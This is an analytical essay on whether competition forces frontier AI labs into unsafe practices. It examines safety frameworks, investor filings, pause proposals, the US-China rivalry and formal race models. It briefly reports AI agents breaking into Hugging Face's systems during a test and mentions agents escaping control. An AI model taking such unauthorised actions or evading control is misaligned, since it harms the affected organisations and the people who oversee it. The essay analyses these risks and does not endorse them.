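# Does competition force AI labs into unsafe practices, or do they choose them?

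## What it would mean for competition to force a lab's hand

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Frontier labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are close behind. People who run the leading labs often say that AI could do grave harm, but also that they cannot be much more careful than their rivals. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

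A lab claims competitive necessity when it says that its rivals' conduct leaves it no acceptable alternative to some practice. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as acceptable and who decides. If such claims are true, criticising individual labs achieves little and only rules for every lab will help, but if they are mostly convenient excuses, labs could behave better now without waiting for anyone else.

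Experts outside the labs see the race as a serious danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. "Competitive dynamics" ranked among the five most severe, with an average rating of 3.49 out of 5. In the experts' judgment, it had on average a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years if nobody added new safeguards. But the definition they worked from already assumed that racing developers release unsafe systems, so they rated how bad that would be without testing whether it happens. Competitive dynamics was not among the five risks that stayed above 10% once the experts assumed practical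 countermeasures, which suggests they think somebody can do something about the race, though perhaps only governments.

### What the labs compete for

AI labs compete for customers, and a model does not stay attractive for long. Anthropic told investors that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to the Hürriyet Daily News article *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The same article cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models (which anyone can download and modify) lag closed ones by about four months on average. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different companies' models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there, so a lab that loses traffic does not necessarily lose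 as much income.

Computing power is AI labs' largest expense. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Some of the labs' suppliers are also their rivals. Anthropic rents capacity from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it warned investors that big cloud companies might favour their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

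With costs this high, labs also compete for capital. Axios reported in *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) that by February 2026 the expense of the race was pushing OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI towards the stock market. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Labs also need researchers, who can leave for a competitor. Anthropic lists failure to keep key staff among its risks for investors, according to Boston 25 News in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Labs want influence over the laws that will govern them as well. In *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), Axios described leading AI companies pressing for a single federal standard in the United States and arguing that conflicting state laws would hold them back.

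### The practices in dispute

An unsafe practice here means an act or omission that raises the risk of serious harm to others above the level the lab could achieve with known precautions. This excludes risk that no known precaution would lower, but holding a model back is a known precaution and is nearly always available.

Short testing and early release usually go together. Labs do much of their safety testing in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, so outsiders rarely know how much time a test needed or how much it got. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has conceded to investors that new models may arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. NDTV Profit reports that the company also admits it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is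 safe enough to release, and a rival's release date could decide such a call without any record of its influence.

Some risky use of AI happens inside labs, out of public view. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quoted Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Labs' security is also largely hidden. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. UA.News reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. That is the company's own count, and without knowing how serious the flaws were, it is hard to say whether it reflects earlier neglect or routine maintenance at a large software firm.

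Labs have also loosened their commitments. Most of the large ones publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's requires it to halt development at the highest risk level until specified safeguards meet the standard, according to Bengio and colleagues, who also note that outside checks on whether labs comply with such frameworks remain limited. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and grades the labs, found that the largest companies had weakened key safety pledges as their models grew more powerful. The best-known case is Anthropic's change in 2026 to its commitment to pause. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that once banned military uses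 and had reversed course by 2026. Either rivals' conduct or the size of defence budgets might explain that reversal.

The last practice is training that outruns safeguards. Here the precaution is to wait, and a lab can do it. At the end of November 2026 Anthropic said that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. (Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data.)

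### Competitive pressure is a matter of degree

People talk about competitive pressure as if a lab either faced it or did not. It is more useful to treat it as a quantity, namely how much a firm's position against its rivals worsens if it spends more time or money on safety. Write $P$ for the lab's chance of winning and $s$ for the effort it has moved from speed to safety, and hold the rivals' effort fixed. The pressure on the lab is then

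$$-\frac{dP}{ds},$$

the chance of winning that it loses with each further unit of effort moved.

Suppose two labs are level, each with a 50% chance of releasing the better model this year. If one moves a tenth of its engineers from speed to safety, its chance drops to 40%. If that lab had a two-year lead, the same move might only lower its chance from 97% to 96%, so it would face a tenth of the pressure to keep those engineers on speed. A lab far behind also faces little pressure, since a little more effort on speed would hardly change its chances. Pressure is also low when luck mostly decides who wins.

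Competitive pressure can differ between labs in the same race, and it can change within a year for one lab as its lead grows or shrinks. It also depends on what the labs are competing for. A lab that delays a release by six weeks might lose a big contract without hurting its standing with researchers.

Competition encourages some kinds of safety. Business customers want a model that follows instructions and does not leak their data, so working on these can help a lab compete. The problem is precautions that nobody pays for. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, which gives companies less reason to prevent them, and that a lab that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors.

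Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals who accept no such limits, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If that is right, precautions put a lab at a competitive disadvantage. Most of the disagreement is about how large that disadvantage is, which can't be determined from the warning.

### Three meanings of "forced"

Even very strong competitive pressure only puts a lab at a disadvantage if it resists. The claim that competition *forced* a lab to act unsafely is stronger, and people mean at least three different things by it.

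1. No alternative: nothing else was possible.
2. Ruin: other courses were possible, but every one of them would have destroyed the firm.
3. Price: other courses were possible and the firm would have survived them, but they cost more than its leaders were willing to pay.

Larch, a hypothetical AI lab, has finished a model. Its own plan calls for six more weeks of tests on whether the model helps people break into computer systems, but a rival will release a comparable model in three weeks. Larch's sales staff estimate that waiting will cost 8% of next year's revenue. The company has enough cash to operate for two years. Its leaders release the model at once, and the chief executive tells reporters that competition left them no choice.

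Larch could have waited, or sold access to a few vetted customers while the tests ran. Waiting would have lost it 8% of its revenue, which a firm with two years of cash can survive. So its rival did not force the release in the sense of leaving Larch no alternative, or in the sense that waiting would have ruined it. But suppose Larch's leaders had agreed beforehand never to give up more than 3% of revenue for a safety measure. Waiting would then have exceeded their limit, and in that sense the rival did force the release.

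If Larch's leaders were replaced by people who would give up 10%, nothing would force the release any more, even though the rival, the date and the expected loss would be the same. Whether a release is forced in the price sense therefore depends as much on the firm's leaders as on the market. Almost any decision made for money can count as forced in this sense, so calling a release forced in this way is a weak defence. For this to be a case of ruin, the facts about the firm would have to be different. Larch might, for example, have cash for two months and a lender that will call in its loan if the release slips.

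The no-alternative sense of "forced" hardly ever applies to an unsafe practice. If nothing safer was possible, the lab could not have reduced the risk, so the practice was not unsafe by the definition above. The main disagreement is over whether a safer practice would have ruined the lab or only left it worse off.

A six-week delay is realistic, since Anthropic's postponement was at least that long. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The postponement was probably nowhere near ruinous. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, cites the prospectus as listing $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, before the stock-market listing raised more. The company also has cloud contracts of around $450 billion over seven to ten years,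 most of which it cannot cancel. That comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, so a lab in this position can afford a late model much more easily than a failed one. These are rough calculations from the company's own figures, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

Whether competition forces a lab's hand also depends on whose willingness to accept a loss counts. Leaders might accept a loss that their shareholders would not, in which case the leaders' jobs are at risk but the firm is not. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little power to threaten its leaders in this way. According to the filing, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit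 corporation, and the law therefore requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, so its leaders could hardly claim that the law made them put revenue first.

### Explanation, excuse and justification

"Our rivals made us do it" can also do three different jobs, and speakers slide between them.

The claim that competition forced a lab's hand can be meant as an explanation. The rival's release date explains why Larch skipped its tests, as a dry summer explains a forest fire. Someone can fully accept that explanation and still think Larch's release was disgraceful.

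A person who has an excuse did something wrong but doesn't deserve blame for it, like a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint. An act is justified if it wasn't wrong in the circumstances, such as breaking the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital.

If competition only made the safer choice more expensive for Larch, that explains what its leaders did but does not so far excuse it. The threat of ruin might excuse them, though less so if their own decisions put the lab in that position. A lab that signs contracts it can only meet by releasing a new model every few months has helped create the pressure it faces, so whether it is to blame depends on its decision to sign them.

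Justifying the release takes a separate argument. Larch's leaders would have to show that releasing at once was better than waiting, taking into account everyone's interests, including those of the people whose computers the model might help to attack. The revenue Larch would lose by waiting supports that claim only slightly. A lab could also justify a release that nobody forced on it, if the benefits to the public were large enough.

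The claim that competition forced AI labs into unsafe practices is close to environmental determinism, the view that a firm's surroundings settle what it does or whether it survives. The claim that the labs chose those practices is closer to strategic choice, the view that those who hold power in a firm decide its course. Competition may also have forced some decisions and left others open. For example, a lab may have had very little say in how much computing power to buy but a great deal in whether to test for another two weeks. This third answer is easy to agree with, but it is too vague to be useful until someone names the practice, the lab and the date, and says whether waiting would have ruined the lab or only caused a loss its leaders were unwilling to accept.

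## The labs' case that they cannot slow down alone

The labs' best argument against slowing down alone is that doing so would make the world less safe. A lab can make this argument even if it could easily afford to wait, so pointing to Anthropic's cash reserves does not rebut it. The lab is claiming that carrying on is morally right as well as profitable.

The argument combines three claims:

1. A lab that slows down while others do not will lose customers, staff and funding to them.
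2. The technology will arrive anyway, built by someone less careful.
3. The careful lab will lose its influence over how other labs behave and what laws governments pass.

Anthropic argues in its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the careful developers would no longer be in a position to study how to make AI safe.

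That last point depends on how much researchers need the newest models to study the dangers of AI. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they need them a great deal. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them for such risks to studying human psychology in bacteria. If he is right, a lab that falls two years behind can't do the most useful safety work unless its rivals give it access to their models.

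*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) likened the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Some people inside the labs clearly want a way out, since they have said things they would have little reason to say if they only wanted an excuse to race. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called on the labs to coordinate. Axios reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

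The argument is older than OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the short email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman gave no reason to think that Google would be careless. He and Musk founded OpenAI with others that December. Amodei later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says was meant to be a more safety-focused alternative. So the belief that someone else would build AI badly has helped to create at least two new labs, and each gave the existing labs another rival. Google alone might have done worse, but nobody can check that.

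### Promises that depend on rivals

The labs have also written the argument into their safety frameworks as conditional commitments, which lapse or loosen depending on what rivals do.

In an April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only after confirming that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism at the time.

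OpenAI presumably means more protective than the rival's safeguards, which is a low bar because the clause only applies when those safeguards are poor. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet, but how much harder depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps anyone find flaws in software. Attackers can already use it, so a second model with the same ability may not help them much more, and OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk. That argument is much weaker for AI agents that get out of control. If a rival's agents are already breaking into other companies' computers, a second set of badly controlled agents can do further damage.

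OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, but it has promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders should at least learn of it. The clause was apparently still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI assessed its Astra model under the Preparedness Framework and, in *Path to Astra*, linked to the April 2025 update. The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

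Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped a general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A footnote in the 2024 version had already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of these recommendations had been Anthropic's own unilateral commitments.

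Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version. It said that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements without help.

Of these, only the difficulty of meeting the requirements alone is directly about what a single lab can do, and even that difficulty is not mainly due to rivals. Anthropic's example was protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND had called that level of security "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic would still be unable to reach that standard if OpenAI stopped work. Rivals matter because, under the old policy, a lab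 that could not meet the standard would have had to stop while others carried on.

Anthropic says that a careful lab's pause could leave the world less safe. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also says that it put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place "unilaterally and at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Up to February 2026, then, Anthropic had found the precautions it had promised manageable. It loosened the policy because it expected later precautions to be much harder.

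There is a good case for changing a promise before you have to break it. Anthropic says it could instead have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, which would have looked better but been less honest. But outsiders can't check a forecast of future losses as they could check an actual loss, and the company benefits from the looser policy its forecast supports.

### What Anthropic still promises about rivals

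An appendix to the policy, already present in Version 3.0, lists commitments that depend on competitors. The July 2026 edition contains these:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
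| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

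The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" AI. The term covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

They also leave out the case that the labs worry about most, in which a less careful rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic has no significant lead and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures, so it has not promised to delay. It would also have no obligation to wait if it were a year ahead but lacked clear evidence of that. The company admits that it will often not know which situation it is in.

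*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the company's April 2026 clarification that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. The July edition adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic has declined to promise a pause in advance, but it has not said that pausing is impossible, which matters to the argument that competition leaves labs no choice.

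Google DeepMind's framework contained a broader condition than either of these, because it did not require a rival to release anything dangerous first. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's definition of risk included a comparison with other models. Its 2025 framework reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so a rival's release could lower the rating of Meta's model without Meta invoking an exception.

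### What the labs tell the public and investors

In June 2026 Anthropic called on leading labs to slow down or pause together. It wanted well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with some way to verify that they had. It also said that one lab pausing alone would accomplish much less, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), because the lab would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. A pause by one lab may still achieve something, however, and how much could depend on whether it lasts six weeks or two years.

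OpenAI's leaders have made similar statements. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. They also wrote that OpenAI's own pause in September had carried a real cost, though this claim comes from the company itself.

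Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus warns investors that precautions might slow the company's gains relative to competitors. On thezvi's reading, it also goes further. It says that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not otherwise slow the pace of AI by itself, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which means getting AI to build the next generation of AI. A month earlier, Amodei had written publicly that this kind of self-improvement could outrun people's ability to control AI and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". His warning and the company's claim that it cannot compete without the technology could both be true, and if they are, the company is under severe pressure.

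But the prospectus is poor evidence of how severe that risk is. A company selling shares has a legal reason to list even unlikely dangers, because investors may sue over any it leaves out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the same filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also had a reason to understate its willingness to make sacrifices, because few investors want to hear that a company will give up revenue for the public good. thezvi thinks the filing does play down how willing Anthropic is to make real sacrifices for safety.

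### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but thinks a lab can also use competition to raise standards, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that this means showing that a responsible practice is workable and then relying on something like market forces to spread it, rather than building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

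Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, and a researcher with several offers chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the researcher to explain the choice to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

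A lab that spends time on safety may lose some customers but gain some researchers, so competition for staff could give labs a reason to be careful. The evidence that competition for staff has changed other companies' behavior is Amodei's own account of what they did, and they might have had other reasons to change.

Anthropic points out that within months of its first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and that some companies later added filters like its own against biological weapons. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same.

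These practices do little to weaken a lab's position in the race. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Rivals can copy such a practice cheaply, but a rival that copies a long delay gives up sales it could have gained by not delaying. So one lab's example may work well for spreading evaluators and filters but badly for spreading delays, which the labs say they cannot manage alone.

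Labs can also imitate one another's exceptions. OpenAI published its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own policy. There is no evidence that the clause led to the rewrite, but there is also no evidence that imitation led to the frameworks Anthropic counts as a success.

Amodei concedes that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but he thinks its record supports his strategy overall.

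This concession weakens the claim that the technology will arrive anyway. If a lab speeds up the field by being ahead, it should slow the field at least a little by holding back. Amodei adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, so a lab that delayed and dropped to second place would lose only some of its influence. These points do not show that the strategy is wrong, but they make slowing down alone look less futile than the labs' strongest statements suggest.

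### Rivals at home and rivals in China

A lab that says "our rivals won't stop" may mean another American lab or China, and the two put different kinds of pressure on it.

The United States government could relieve much of the commercial pressure that American labs put on one another by imposing a rule on all of them. Amodei has argued for regulation partly because it would cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as The American Conservative quotes him.

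The main worry about China is national power. Amodei writes that if companies like his did not build AI, it could end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was blunter in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An American law can't bind Chinese labs, so this worry would remain even if every American lab agreed to slow down. It is an argument against a national slowdown, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic could tolerate releasing a model six weeks after OpenAI.

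Chinese labs compete with American ones for customers. Many users have moved to cheaper Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But these models compete largely on price. An American lab could respond by cutting its prices or making its models cheaper to run, neither of which requires shorter safety tests.

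The fear of a Chinese lead also needs more support than the labs usually give it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a small advantage in the best model would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. If a three-month lead hardly matters to national security, competition with China gives a lab no reason to avoid a three-month delay.

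### Would someone else really do it, and do it worse?

The labs' weakest argument is that someone else will build the technology anyway. This is a good reason not to wait only if a rival lab is close behind and no safer.

Larch, the hypothetical lab from before, can show why closeness matters. Write $d$ for the length of Larch's delay and $L$ for its lead, meaning the time its closest rival would need to match its best model. If the rival carries on at its usual speed, Larch's delay postpones the arrival of the new capability by

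$$\min(d, L).$$

Suppose Larch has a four-month lead over its nearest rival. If it delays its model by six weeks, the world gets a model that capable six weeks later, since nobody else can release a comparable one in that time. If it delays by a year, the world gets one only four months later, from the rival, and Larch spends the other eight months behind. If Larch has no lead, its delay doesn't change when the world gets such a model.

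The formula leaves out two reasons to wait. Larch could use the time to make its model safer, which would help its customers and anyone the model might harm, even if a rival had already released something similar. A delay could also slow any rivals that train their models on the output of Larch's, a practice called distillation. Amodei has repeatedly accused Chinese labs of illegally distilling Claude.

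For restraint to do the harm that Anthropic describes, the customers, researchers and influence that Larch loses must also go to a lab that takes more risks. If the rival is just as careful as Larch, a delay moves customers from one careful lab to another, which hurts Larch but does not make the world less safe.

Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI, seems to meet the condition of being close, but it is less clear that it meets the condition of being more dangerous. Alberto thinks that these two companies dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. In October, thezvi thought that Anthropic had the best model but might keep that position only until OpenAI's next release. On danger, the evidence against OpenAI includes a test in July in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Amodei himself says that similar, less severe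 incidents happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and OpenAI has matched Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks the company is trying its best but says it does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. If neither lab knows how to make such a system safe, it matters less which of them builds it first.

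There is a better case that Chinese labs are less safe, at least when they release open models, because users can strip out such a model's safeguards and the developer can't take it back. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards agency has called for monitoring of AI because it may go beyond human control. But this official concern does not show how carefully a particular lab tests its models.

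Chinese labs appear to be further behind, however. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months on average, though the gap may be much smaller in some abilities, such as coding, and may not last. If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese open models would probably not overtake a leading American lab that waited six weeks, but they might well overtake one that waited a year. The argument from China therefore has very little force against a short delay, though it has some against a long halt.

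A rival stepped in quickly when Anthropic refused, early in 2026, to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. If the critics are right, Anthropic's refusal mostly changed which company did the work. But the refusal also brought Anthropic new users, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

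Each lab also judges for itself whether its rivals are less careful. Altman thought it would be better if Google did not build advanced AI first, and Amodei left Altman's company to start a more careful one. If two labs each carry on because they believe the other is more reckless, at least one of them is wrong.

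## What models of a race show about safety

A lab that says it cannot slow down alone is predicting how its rivals would respond. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when that prediction would be right. They make assumptions about what each lab wants and how much precautions slow it down, then calculate what the labs would do. The results show when competition would leave a lab with little choice, but not how any real lab behaves.

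### A leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later work on AI races regularly cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works as intended.

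A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, and one with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by $D$, and write $s$ for the leader's safety level. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than $D$ below the leader's, so the most it can get by overtaking is just under $s - D$. If it stays behind, the leader wins and succeeds with probability $s$, which is worth $s(1 - e)$ to the follower. The follower therefore overtakes only if

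$$s - D > s(1 - e), \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > \frac{D}{e}.$$

The leader wants to win with as much safety as it can, so it goes up to that limit and no further:

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{e}\right).$$

This agrees with the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3, which is better for it than getting nothing. The leader has to lower its level to 0.2, where the follower could overtake only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. If the leader wins at 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%.

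If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5, because the follower would get at most 0.3 by overtaking and already gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind. The chance of disaster falls to 50%. If the lead also doubles to 0.4, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

The $e$ in this calculation is the follower's enmity toward the leader. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation doesn't use the leader's. If the follower is desperate to win, a friendly leader has no more room for caution than a hostile one. This supports the labs' claim that their rivals set the limits.

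The same arithmetic counts against the claim that a careful lab's restraint would leave the world less safe. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 over a follower at maximum enmity. The leader announces that it will be completely safe whatever happens, and the follower believes it. The follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster drops from 80% to about 20%. A leader whose own enmity, $e$, was below 0.75 would prefer this to winning with a safety level of 0.2, since $0.8(1 - e)$ is then more than 0.2.

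Armstrong and colleagues don't consider such an announcement. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the follower didn't know about the leader's restraint, it might drop all precautions and win, which would be the worst possible result. So in this model, one team's restraint can help a great deal or do serious harm, depending on whether the other team sees it and believes it in time.

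### More teams, and teams that know more

The paper also covers races with more than two teams and with less information. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
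| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, for example, having more teams makes it more likely that one is just behind the leader. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability. Then only the weak ones take large risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

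Teams that don't know where they stand in the race are safer here because they can't tell whether cutting corners would gain them anything. The paper's abstract says that danger increases the more teams know about capabilities, but its results are more mixed. At low enmity, publishing every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams and both $e$ and $\mu$ at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

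Race models differ on whether the field will be crowded. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) argue that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race that requires heavy spending on research. They thought the number of competitors would stay small because the technology is so difficult.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger. In its model, firms race to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level). Each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed, and putting more into speed raises its chance of arriving first. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes disaster more likely once somebody reaches AGI.

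When there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

That explains why a firm would race, but it is a poor justification. In the model, each additional firm increases the danger to everyone, including people who never had a chance at the prize, so a firm that stays in the race because the danger exists anyway is adding to it.

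The Chicago model also supports the labs' case for entering the race more than their case for not slowing down. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can afford to spend on both speed and safety, but past the critical number of firms it makes disaster more likely.

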